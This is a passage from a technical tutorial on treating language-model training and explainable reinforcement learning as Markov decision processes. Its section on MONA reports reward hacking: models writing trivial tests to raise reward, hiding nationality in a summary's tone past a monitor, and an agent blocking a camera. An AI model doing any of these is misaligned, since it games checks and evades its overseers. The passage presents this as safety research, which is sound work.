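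All the randomness comes from the policy, because appending a given token to a given text always produces the same result. The text only gets longer, so a state can't recur within a response. There are also far too many states to list in a table. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, as in Meta's Llama 3, a prompt has about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token continuations.

### Why γ is almost always 1

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all software for training language models sets γ to 1. A response has a limited length, so its total reward is finite without discounting. A smaller γ would also penalise long answers. At γ = 0.999, a reward that arrives after 5,000 tokens is multiplied by about 0.007, so a model would do better to guess immediately, even with only a 1% chance of being right.

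With γ = 1, a correct answer earns the same return whether it takes 200 tokens or 5,000, although the longer answer takes more time and computing power. A γ slightly below 1 would favour the shorter answer, but it has to be very close to 1 to avoid favouring short answers that are less accurate. Suppose a model can be right 80% of the time after 1,000 tokens or 90% of the time after 3,000. The longer answer has the higher expected return only if 0.9γ²⁰⁰⁰ > 0.8, which means γ must be above about 0.99994. At γ = 0.9999, training would give up ten percentage points of accuracy to save 2,000 tokens.

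Researchers can also reward speed without discounting. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) give the model a reward of 1 for every token of its budget from the first correct solution onwards. With a budget of H tokens, a solution at token T earns H − T + 1. If the budget is 4,000, the faster strategy in the example earns about 2,401 on average and the slower one 901. This reward therefore favours speed much more strongly than discounting with a γ just below 1.

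### Success first, brevity second

Ayoub and colleagues tested mild discounting in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. If a response succeeds at token τ, its discounted reward is γ^(τ−1). Write ε for 1 − γ. When ε is small, this is approximately 1 − (τ−1)ε. Averaging over all responses gives

J ≈ p [1 − ε(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of the successful responses. As ε approaches zero, any difference in p outweighs the length term. If two policies have the same p, the one with the smaller L is better. A Blackwell optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies that achieve it, the shortest successful responses.

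The approximation is only good when γ is very close to 1. With a length limit of H tokens, the error is at most ε²(H−1)(H−2)/2. For the 786-token limit in one experiment, guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires γ above 0.9998. The researchers chose γ by lowering it as far as they could without reducing accuracy during training, rather than calculating it from the theory.

They also discounted only the tokens in which the model reasons, so the reward for a response was

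γᴷ × (1 if correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting

with K the number of reasoning tokens. When they discounted the whole response instead, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by about 0.5 to 1%. The model sometimes left out formatting tags that the grader needed, or dropped zeros from long numbers. A further penalty kept the model from changing too quickly, because it could otherwise learn to stop early and forget how to reason.

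The table shows some of the results. MATH contains harder problems than GSM8K, and the last four sets are mostly competition maths.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
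| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Llama 3 8B also kept its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, with responses 13% and 22% shorter. Phi-4's responses became 33 to 43% shorter, and its accuracy rose on three sets but fell on Olympiad. The theory doesn't predict the accuracy gains, and some may be due to chance. AIME has only 30 problems, so the improvement there is less than two problems on average.

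In a separate test with Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ further kept shortening the responses but eventually reduced accuracy. The results show that a suitable γ existed for these models and problems, but not that every γ near 1 preserves accuracy. The effect of γ is fairly easy to explain because it penalizes longer reasoning. At γ = 0.9999, for example, a hundred extra tokens reduce the reward for a correct answer by about 1%.

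### When an action is a whole turn

A model that searches the web or edits files works in turns. It writes a response, such as a search query, then reads the result the environment returns before writing again. The environment does not change while the model is writing the query, so most single tokens have no effect on it. *Let It Flow* (2025) therefore argues that single tokens are the wrong unit of action, and groups the tokens that together change the environment into one action.

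More often, researchers treat the model's complete response in a turn as the action and the history before it as the state. *SeeUPO* (2026) notes that a single-turn task is then a contextual bandit, where the agent sees a situation, acts once and receives a reward. A task with several turns is an ordinary MDP whose transitions depend on the outside world.

The model observes only part of that world. It may receive a page of search results but not the website's database, or an error message but not the bug that caused it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) therefore describes the problem as a POMDP. Researchers usually give the model the history and rely on it to pick out the relevant parts, instead of calculating a belief about what is hidden. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), for example, defines the state as the interaction history.

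When the reward comes at the end, the model also has to learn which earlier turns helped. Suppose a research agent has a 30% chance of success, and a good search raises this to 60%. The agent then wastes five turns before finding the answer. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular training method, compares the final reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task. It gives every token in the attempt the same credit, so the wasted turns get as much credit as the search.

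Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate state values. If its estimates were perfect, the search would get a credit of 0.3 for raising the value from 0.3 to 0.6, and the wasted turns would get none. PPO can assign credit this way to tokens or to turns.

*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Turn-level PPO had the higher average reward in all five combinations of task and model. The gains were only 0.01 to 0.03 on WebShop, but on Sokoban the larger model's reward rose from 2.90 to 3.74. GRPO training crashed in three of the five combinations. Li and colleagues suggest that values are harder to learn at the token level because some steps add one token and others add a whole page from the environment.

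They also found that token-level PPO needed γ = 1, while γ = 0.99 worked well when applied per turn. The values differ because a token is a much shorter step than a turn. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 20 turns away keeps a weight of 0.82, but a reward 5,000 tokens away keeps a weight of only about 10⁻²². The drawback of discounting per turn is that it discounts a turn of ten tokens as much as one of a thousand.

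When γ = 1, a policy has the same expected return whether each action is a token or a whole turn. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves this. The returns match because the probability of a turn is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the final reward is the same. The choice between tokens and turns can still affect how well the model learns.

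Ren and colleagues first looked at a critic's estimates in 2,048 attempts by a search agent. In a typical attempt, about 90% of the variation in estimated value was between turns and only 10% within them. They then built a method that assigns credit to each turn and redistributes it among the turn's tokens without changing the average. The table shows the share of tasks that a model with 4 billion parameters solved on the first attempt:

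| Credit | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| token-level PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| by turn, equal within each turn | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| by turn, then redistributed among tokens | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |

Most of the improvement came from redistributing credit within turns, even though the critic's estimates varied least there. The turn is a useful unit for passing credit back through a long task, but some tokens within a turn matter more than others. For example, a search query might depend on one well-chosen name. Each of the two turn-based settings had only one training run, so the one-point gain in the first column could easily be due to chance.

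The methods in the last two rows also differ from PPO in how they correct for training data that come from a slightly older version of the model. PPO corrects token by token, while these methods use the change in probability of the whole turn. Switching the full method back to token-by-token corrections lowered its BrowseComp-Plus score from 48.1% to 45.7%.

### Optimising one step at a time

Passing credit back from the end can also teach a model to cheat. An early action may earn reward only because it makes a later grader easier to fool. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when at least two steps are necessary and neither would be enough alone. Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA). The agent is trained to choose

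π(s) = the action a with the largest r(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Future rewards don't count, as if γ were 0. MONA uses the overseer's estimate in place of the Bellman equation's value of the next state, which comes from the rewards the agent will actually receive.

With ordinary planning, a large enough bonus for docking on a low battery makes the delivery robot drain its battery on purpose. Under MONA, draining the battery earns no credit for the later bonus. Delivering earns a reward of 2 immediately, so the robot delivers unless the overseer approves of draining.

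Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. An automatic grader checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were trivial to pass. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

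In the second environment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. By design, nationality perfectly predicted which decision would be rewarded. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, the model didn't learn to do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

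A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but this probably wasn't why the model hid it. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions instead, and the ordinary model still used the hidden code.

The third environment was a small grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one of the boxes and then push both into the hole for extra reward. Agents that optimised over longer horizons did this, but the one-step agent didn't.

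An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good long-term plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. The paper's example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", a Go move that baffled experts before they recognised it as brilliant. In principle, though, the agent can still be optimal, because if approval equals the true discounted value of continuing optimally, the formula becomes the Bellman optimality equation. If approval comes from the values of an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert, for the same reason that a round of policy iteration can't make a policy worse.

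MONA also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers. And it gives the agent a reason to mislead the overseer about whether its action will help. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

The overseer must also judge actions without observing their results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decisions of a separate, fixed model, the hidden code reappeared. The summariser had learned to influence that model through its tone. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems and recommended better monitoring first.

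An accurate overseer may be hard to build. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used published data from a neural-network version of the camera task. Ordinary training had led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, and MONA in none. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned classifier. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did what its designer wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. These results don't yet show that learned approval is safe, because they come from short, mostly single runs and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to cheat.

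### What the model explains when the state is the whole history

Text generation trivially satisfies the Markov property when the state is the entire text so far. Any process that produces a sequence can be described as an MDP in the same way, so the description tells us nothing about language.

The MDP description also adds little when training gives a whole response one score and every token the same credit. GRPO is usually applied to maths problems this way, and one could equally describe it as a bandit problem in which each action is a whole response. The sequential description starts to matter when the training method estimates the value of unfinished text.

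Researchers can measure those values, but a critic may not learn them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, took thousands of unfinished maths solutions and had a model complete each one 20 times. The share of correct completions estimates the state's value. On problems it hadn't seen, PPO's critic was off by 0.161 on average. Using the average score for the whole problem gave an error of 0.164, so the critic had learned almost nothing about which partial solutions were going well.

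Chen and colleagues reduced the error to 0.136 by grouping partial solutions that contained the same numbers and averaging their final scores. This didn't help with science questions, where numbers are rarer. Their more general method compares the model's internal representations of the text. Both methods treat some histories as alike.

When an agent discards part of its history, the Markov property is no longer guaranteed. Yang and colleagues describe agents that replace old turns with a summary to save space. If the summary leaves out a failed attempt, the agent may repeat it, just as the robot with a worn battery kept returning to its dock. The prediction test for a Markov state also applies to these summaries.

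The MDP also helps predict what a change to training will do. The discounting experiment tested the prediction that a γ just below 1 would shorten answers without making them less accurate, and it mostly did. MONA's designers used the same framework to identify which future rewards could encourage cheating. These predictions are about what training favours, and they don't settle whether the trained model is itself pursuing reward.

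## Explaining decisions and policies from the model

A building manager who sees the delivery robot dock mid-morning may want to know why. The robot docks because docking has the higher Q value, but telling the manager that 12.41 is more than 12.17 won't help much. The model contains better explanations, and which one to use depends on the question.

### What people ask

In *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, a review of robots that explain themselves, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026) list typical questions: what the robot is going to do, how, why, why it did one thing instead of another, and what if it had acted differently. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts over 250 papers by whether they explain a single action, a sequence of events or a whole policy. Each question has its own quantity in an MDP:

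| Question | Quantity | Answer for a robot on a low battery |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action and not that one? | difference in Q, split into kinds of reward | docking gives up 1 in slow deliveries and gains 1.24 in normal ones |
| What will it do from now on? | discounted occupancy | 6.21 normal deliveries, with later ones counting for less |
| What happens next, and when? | probability of each event at each later step | charged for certain after one step, 50% after two, 75% after three |
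| What if it had done something else? | a simulated run, or Q for the other action | one slow delivery, then docking |
| How does it behave in general? | the policy, in selected states or as a few rules | deliver when charged, dock when low |

A Q value alone doesn't explain a decision well, because it is a total over the whole future and doesn't show which rewards the agent expects or when. Most of that total may also have nothing to do with the decision. Docking has a Q value of 12.41, but the robot would still get 11.17 of that from normal deliveries if it made one slow delivery first. Adding 1 to every reward would raise both Q values by 10 without changing the choice.

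### Splitting a value by kind of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of a racing agent that swerves. Its Q values don't reveal whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle. Their remedy is to split the reward into named parts that add up to the whole. Each part c then has its own Q value under the same policy π:

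Q_c(s, a) = r_c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Q_c(s′, π(s′))

These values add up to the ordinary Q because expected values and sums can be taken in either order. For the robot on a low battery, with the best policy from the next step on, the split is:

| First action | Normal deliveries | Slow deliveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock | 12.41 | 0 | 12.41 |
| deliver slowly | 11.17 | 1 | 12.17 |
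| difference | +1.24 | −1 | +0.24 |

We can give the manager a contrastive explanation. Docking now gives up one slow delivery, worth 1, but brings all the later normal deliveries forward by one step, which is worth 1.24. Docking now is therefore better by 0.24.

The explanation has to state what docking now is compared with, which here is a single slow delivery followed by docking. Compared with never docking again, docking now gains 12.41 from normal deliveries and gives up 10 from slow ones.

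With many kinds of reward, the list of differences gets long. Suppose route A beats route B by 5 on speed, 3 on energy and 1 on noise, but loses by 6 on wheel wear and 0.5 on lift use. Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages, which here are speed and energy (8 against 6.5). They then add the fewest disadvantages that outweigh speed alone, to show why energy is needed too. Wheel wear is enough (6 against 5), so the user sees three reasons instead of five.

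This method needs a reward that divides into parts people recognise, and the choice of parts affects the explanation. If the designer counted normal and slow deliveries as one part, the explanation would be a single difference of 0.24 and would not show any trade-off.

### Why the explanation must include γ

The gain of 1.24 depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.6, the robot's best choice on a low battery is slow delivery, and the explanation has to run the other way:

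| γ | Normal deliveries gained by docking | Slow deliveries given up | Net gain from docking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.71 | 1.86 | −0.14 |
| 0.7 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 1.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 1.32 | 1 | 0.32 |

The parts change sharply between the first two rows because the robot's later behaviour also changes. At γ = 0.6, a robot that delivers slowly now will always deliver slowly, so docking replaces many slow deliveries instead of one.

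A manager who hears only that "docking leads to more normal deliveries" can't tell how close the decision was, or that a less patient robot would do the opposite. A fuller answer would be: "A reward one step later counts for 10% less. With that discount, docking gains 1.24 and loses 1. If later rewards counted for a third less per step, the two options would be equal." If γ is only a planning factor, the explanation should include that too.

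### Learning the parts correctly

An agent can learn the parts from experience, but running ordinary Q-learning separately for each kind of reward and adding up the results gives the wrong values. This method learns each part as if later actions will serve that part alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues call it HRA, after an earlier system that used it to speed up learning.

The part of the value for normal deliveries is calculated as if the robot will always dock when its battery is low, and the part for slow deliveries as if it never will. On a low battery, the sum for slow delivery is 11.17 + 10 = 21.17, which is more than any policy can earn, and the sum for docking is 12.41 + 7.36 = 19.78. The robot therefore delivers slowly forever and earns 10, and any explanation based on these values would include normal deliveries that it will never make.

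Juozapaitis and colleagues saw the same failure in a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure. An HRA agent stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its separate value estimates for each type of reward showed that it expected to collect some gold and still come back for the treasure, although its actual policy did neither.

To fix this, the learner chooses the next action once, by the total value, and updates every part as if the agent will take that action. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with a table of values, each part then converges to its correct value under the best policy. Another method learns the values of the policy that the agent follows during training, including its random exploratory actions. These values can be misleading if the agent stops exploring after training.

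Splitting the reward also helped the researchers find errors. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, HRA gave large positive values to parts of the reward that could only be penalties. They traced this to small positive errors that the training software produced early on, which then compounded. In agents that landed well, the shaping rewards dominated nearly every decision, even close to the ground, where a crash should have mattered most.

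Potential-based shaping cancels out when we compare actions in the same state. If the shaping part of the values decides such a comparison, that is a sign that the shaping doesn't follow the potential-based formula or that the learned values are inaccurate.

### The fewest facts that justify an action

Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, build explanations from discounted occupancies. Their method has five steps:

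1. Group the states by the reward they give.
2. Calculate the discounted number of visits to each group if the agent takes the recommended action and then follows the best policy.
3. Multiply each number by the group's reward. The products add up to the value of the action.
4. Include the most useful products one by one, and assume the lowest possible reward for the visits left out. Stop when the total exceeds the Q value of every other action.
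5. Put each included number into a ready-made sentence.

The result is sufficient because its facts prove that the action is best, and minimal because no shorter list would prove this. For the robot on a low battery, one fact is enough because 6.21 normal deliveries at 2 each make 12.41, which exceeds 12.17 even if everything else earns nothing.

The ready-made sentence is less successful. Khan and colleagues' program describes a number as "higher than any other action" only if it is at least twice the next highest. Docking leads to normal deliveries "about 6.21 times", and making one slow delivery first would lead to 5.59, so the program would describe docking's number as "as high as any other action". A reader could conclude that the choice makes no difference, although the gap of 0.62 deliveries is the only reason to dock. The threshold is adjustable, but giving both numbers would be clearer.

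The explanations stay short even for large problems. One of Khan and colleagues' test programs, which recommends university courses, has 117 million states, but the explanations for 182 starting states each needed only one or two facts. Another program prompts people with dementia through washing their hands, and its explanations needed at most 6 of 19 possible facts. They generally needed more facts when the second-best action was closer in value to the best.

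Discounting makes these counts hard to interpret. In one explanation, the hand-washing program does nothing because this leads to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". The program looks 100 steps ahead with γ = 0.95, so the discounted count can't exceed 19.9. If the unprompted steps are spread evenly, 12.71 corresponds to about 64 of the 100 steps. Khan and colleagues warn that such numbers may confuse users. They suggest reading 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops at each step, which is natural only if the process might actually stop.

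The method needs the transition probabilities or good estimates of the occupancies. The discounted counts also don't show when visits happen. A count of 0.7 can mean a 70% chance of a single visit right away or, at γ = 0.95, a single visit that is certain to happen seven steps from now.

### Showing the road not taken

Some people would sooner see consequences than numbers. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) compares the consequences of what the agent does, called the fact, with those of an alternative the user has in mind, called the foil. A contrast like this leaves out whatever both options share. It isn't always easier to use than a complete description, however, as Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*

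Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, object that the 2018 method follows only the most likely future and needs a known model to find it. The first problem can be serious. Suppose a normal delivery leaves the robot's battery charged 60% of the time. On the most likely path after docking, the battery never runs low again and the robot earns a discounted total of 18, but the average over all possible paths is 13.24. The chance that the battery lasts through ten deliveries is only 0.6%.

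*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows simulated runs side by side. At each state, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its usual policy for a few more steps. It saves this run, returns to the original state and continues with the preferred action. In a simulated motorway, the user sees the agent's car in green and a red outline where the car would have been. Amitai and colleagues chose seven steps because the difference takes time to appear, but later decisions matter more in longer runs.

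COViz picks the most informative pairs of runs by the absolute difference between the values of their final states. This measure can mislead because it leaves out rewards earned along the way. Suppose each run of the delivery robot starts with a low battery and lasts two steps. If the robot docks and then makes a normal delivery, it earns 2, but half the time its battery is low again. If it delivers slowly and then docks, it earns only 1 but always ends with a full battery. The second run's final state is therefore always at least as good, even though delivering slowly first is the worse choice.

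The runs show what happened but not why the agent preferred it, so Amitai and colleagues combine them with reward decomposition. COViz needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state. It also shows only one possible future for each action, so a lucky run can make a bad action look good.

The Q value of docking averages over everything that might happen afterwards. The question "What if the robot had docked on Tuesday?" is about a single day, and somebody who saw that day's events knows more than the average reflects, such as that the lift broke down at noon. To answer the question, the simulator has to keep the lift broken and change only the robot's action.

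### Splitting a value by time

Ruggeri and colleagues' own method, temporal policy decomposition, splits Q by future step. If O_h(s, a) is the expected reward h steps after the agent takes a in s, then

Q^π(s, a) = Σ_h γʰ O_h(s, a)

For the robot on a low battery, the first few steps are:

| Step | Expected reward if it docks now | Expected reward if it delivers slowly first | Discounted difference | Running total |
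|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | +1.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.81 | −0.01 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | +0.36 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.375 | 1.25 | +0.07 | 0.26 |

The running total settles at 0.24, but an explanation that stopped after step 2 would make slow delivery look very slightly better. With rewards between −1 and 1, the part of Q left out after H steps is at most γᴴ/(1−γ). The robot's rewards go up to 2, so it takes 51 steps to guarantee that less than 0.1 is missing.

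The same formula works for events. If the outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, O_h is the probability that the event happens at step h. People can interpret these probabilities without knowing γ, because we apply the discount only when we add them up.

Ruggeri and colleagues tried this on a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out. Each move uses a unit of fuel, and one move in ten fails because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi will probably pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it usually refuels first and drops the passenger off around steps 23 to 29. A Q value would be a little lower with 9 units but wouldn't show this change of plan. The probabilities also show that the taxi with 10 units might still refuel if it meets traffic early on.

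To learn these numbers without a model, the agent estimates the total discounted outcome over one step, two steps, three steps and so on. Each estimate builds on the one for the next shorter horizon. Subtracting neighbouring totals and dividing by γʰ gives the outcome at step h. The division magnifies errors, by a factor of about 24 at step 30 if γ is 0.9. Setting γ = 1 avoids this, and the method allows it because a finite sum doesn't need discounting. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) uses an estimator that predicts the agent's next N rewards directly.

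Separate probabilities for each step don't show how events depend on one another. The robot has a 50% chance of being charged after two steps and a 75% chance after three, but a reader can't tell from these figures that a robot with a low battery at step 2 is certain to be charged at step 3.

### Summaries of a whole policy

Watching an agent for hours is one way to learn how it behaves, but most of what it does may be routine. *HIGHLIGHTS*, by Amir and Amir (2018), picks out short clips from states where the choice of action matters most. It measures the importance of a state as

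I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

The program runs the agent in simulation and keeps clips around the most important states so far. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the collection, the new state's clip replaces that one's. In Amir and Amir's experiments with the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, chosen from 50 simulated games. Clips often looked alike, so they added a version that compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary. This version needs a way to measure how similar two states are.

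The delivery robot shows a weakness of this measure. The importance of a charged battery is 13.79 − 12.41 = 1.38, while that of a low battery is 0.24. A summary with room for one state would therefore show the robot making a normal delivery, which readers would already expect, and leave out docking. The measure also depends on the worst action available, so every state would look important if the robot could drive down the stairs from anywhere.

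A more serious problem is that the Q values come from the agent itself. If it has never learned that a wet floor is dangerous, its Q values for the actions there will be nearly equal, and the summary will leave out wet floors. The clips show states where the agent's Q values differ widely between actions, which may not include the states where those values are most wrong.

### Trading a little value for a smaller rule

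A policy can also be written as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The robot's tree has one question, "is the battery low?", and two actions, "dock" if yes and "deliver" if no. For larger problems, an exact tree can be too big to read. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for a small tree that performs at most a stated amount ε worse than the best policy.

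The tool first solves the MDP exactly and records which actions are equally good in each state. It then drops states that the agent never reaches and states where the choice of action makes little or no difference. It builds a tree from the remaining states and cuts off branches that add little. It then calculates the tree's value in the full model, and if the loss is more than ε, it tries again with fewer cuts.

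In one example, a robot crosses a hillside full of obstacles to reach a repair site, and one move in ten slides it south. An exact tree from the earlier version of the tool has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant decisions reduces this to 21 with no loss. Allowing the chance of success to fall by 0.001 reduces it to five, and the rule becomes "go up to the top edge, then right to the border, then down". Across 38 test problems with ε = 0.01, the tool found trees with at most 15 nodes for 30, including single-node trees for 18.

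A tree with a single node can leave out much of what the agent does. When the tree's action isn't available in a state, the tool picks one of the available actions at random. For the delivery robot, the one-node tree "deliver" means making normal deliveries when charged and choosing between docking and slow delivery with equal probability when low. From a full battery, this policy is worth 13.25, only 0.54 less than the best policy. A designer who allowed a 4% loss could therefore get an explanation that doesn't mention recharging.

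The tool needs a complete model, and its guarantee covers only the initial state, so a robot moved to another part of the hill may do much worse. Kinská and colleagues also use undiscounted goals, such as the probability of reaching a target. For a discounted goal, ε would have to be interpreted together with γ, because γ affects the size of the total, and a loss of 0.5 matters more when the total is 14 than when it is 140.

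### When the explanation and the agent disagree

An explanation can describe an agent's calculation correctly and still be wrong about the world. A delivery robot that misjudges how often its battery stays charged can still dock when it should, but it will misstate how much it gains by docking. If it estimated 60% when the true figure was 50%, it would report a gain of 1.32 instead of 1.24. If it estimated 40%, it would report 1.17.

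Errors in learned probabilities tend to be largest for the actions an agent doesn't take, which a contrastive explanation has to compare with the chosen one. Ruggeri and colleagues compared their taxi's learned probabilities with exact ones, found that typical errors were tiny, and concluded that the explanations were reliable. But the largest errors were 0.12 to 0.28 for the taxi's chosen actions, depending on the event, and 0.2 to 0.78 for the others. Explanations that are accurate on average can therefore still be badly wrong about a particular decision.

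With a simulator, the designer can test a contrast by forcing each action many times and comparing the average returns. The robot's returns vary enough that the gap of 0.24 reaches twice its standard error only after about 150 runs of each action. The designer should also check that the parts of a decomposed value add up to the whole.

Some agents don't use Q to choose actions. A policy gradient method, for example, may use a critic's values only during training, and the critic can then assign the highest value to one action while the policy takes another. An explanation based on the critic would give reasons that played no part in the choice, so it is worth checking how often the policy takes the critic's highest-valued action.

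A surrogate is a simpler policy, such as a tree or a set of rules, fitted to the behaviour of an opaque one. Saulières distinguishes surrogates from policies that are understandable by design. A tree from dtControl 2+ε is completely faithful if the robot runs the tree itself. If the robot keeps running its original policy, the tree describes a different agent that does almost as well but may act differently in many states.

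*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules from an agent's behaviour and measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. Separate measurements for each action are useful because overall agreement can be misleading. Suppose a delivery drains the battery only 1% of the time. The rule "always deliver, slowly if necessary" then matches the robot's behaviour in 99% of steps. But a robot that followed this rule would eventually run low and never recharge, earning 1 per step in the long run instead of 1.98.

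### Does maximising reward destroy interpretability?

All these methods recover information that a single value leaves out. Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) argue in *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* that it would be better to keep this information from the start. They say that "reward maximization destroys interpretability" and propose doing without a reward function. A value combines goals, dangers and delays into one number, so nobody can tell from it what the agent might cause. It also depends on one particular reward, so it has to be recalculated when the goals change.

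In their alternative, the designer specifies f_g(s, a), the probability that an action achieves the goal, and f_c(s, a), the probability that it breaks no constraint. The agent maximises κ, the probability of reaching the goal before breaking a constraint:

κ(s) = maxₐ [ f_g f_c + (1 − f_g) f_c Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) κ(s′) ]

Among the actions with the highest probability κ of eventually reaching the goal, Ringstrom and Schrater's method picks the one that gets there soonest. It also records the probability of each success or failure at each place and time. Suppose a robot carrying a parcel upstairs has a 1% chance of falling at each step and, if it doesn't fall, a 20% chance of arriving. Then κ = 0.198 + 0.792κ, so κ = 0.952. The record gives the probability of success as 19.8% at the first step and 15.7% at the second, and the probability of eventually falling as 4.8%. People can understand these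 figures without knowing what a unit of reward is. Ringstrom and Schrater also show how to chain such records together, so that an agent can predict the result of following several policies in a row.

The equation for κ nevertheless has the same form as the Bellman optimality equation, with f_g f_c as the reward and (1 − f_g) f_c as a discount factor that varies with the state and action. On its own, κ is no more informative than any other value, and a reader can't tell from 0.952 when the robot will arrive or how it might fail. The method is interpretable because it records events separately, which an agent that maximises reward can also do. Ruggeri and colleagues' event probabilities provide much of the same information for any policy, and reward decomposition keeps different goals apart. Adding up rewards loses information, but an agent can use the total to make a decision and keep the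 parts for explanation.

Decomposition only partly answers the objection. It shows that the robot traded one slow delivery for earlier normal ones, but it can't justify counting a normal delivery as exactly twice as good as a slow one. The designer chose that number, and if that choice was arbitrary, so is the net gain of 0.24. Ringstrom and Schrater's agent avoids such weights by maximising one probability, but it will then accept any amount of delay or wear for a slightly better chance of success. Their method also needs a goal that the agent can complete, while the delivery robot's work never ends and the manager wants to know how it should divide its time.

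## Testing whether explanations help people

An explanation can describe the delivery robot's calculation correctly and still leave the building manager unable to predict what the robot will do tomorrow. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give it to people and see what they can do with it.

### Setting up the comparison

Participants should resemble the people who will use the explanation. Studies of explanations for the public usually exclude people who have programmed robots, because they already know what a Q value is. Researchers then randomly assign participants to groups. A control group watches the same behaviour and answers the same questions as the others, but receives no explanation.

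The conclusions a study can support depend on what its control group sees. *CausalXRL* (2026) tests whether causal diagrams help people predict an agent's plans in a strategy game. The control group could look back at earlier positions, but people with the diagrams couldn't. This comparison can show whether the diagrams are more useful than looking back, but not how much they would help someone who can also look back.

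Each participant can see one explanation or all of them. Showing every participant all of them requires fewer people, but what participants learn from one explanation can carry over to the next, so researchers usually vary the order.

The number of participants limits how small an effect a study can detect. As a rule of thumb, two groups need about 64 people each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and 16 each for a full standard deviation. Most of the studies below had between 10 and 40 people per group, so they could easily miss a moderate benefit.

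### Measuring what people understand

Researchers measure understanding with tasks that have right answers, such as predicting the agent's next action, ranking its goals by importance, or finding the cause of a failure. In *ReShap* (2026), for example, participants see a position from an Atari game and a simplified policy, and work out which action the policy would take. This tests whether people can read the simplified policy, but not whether they could predict the agent's actions without it.

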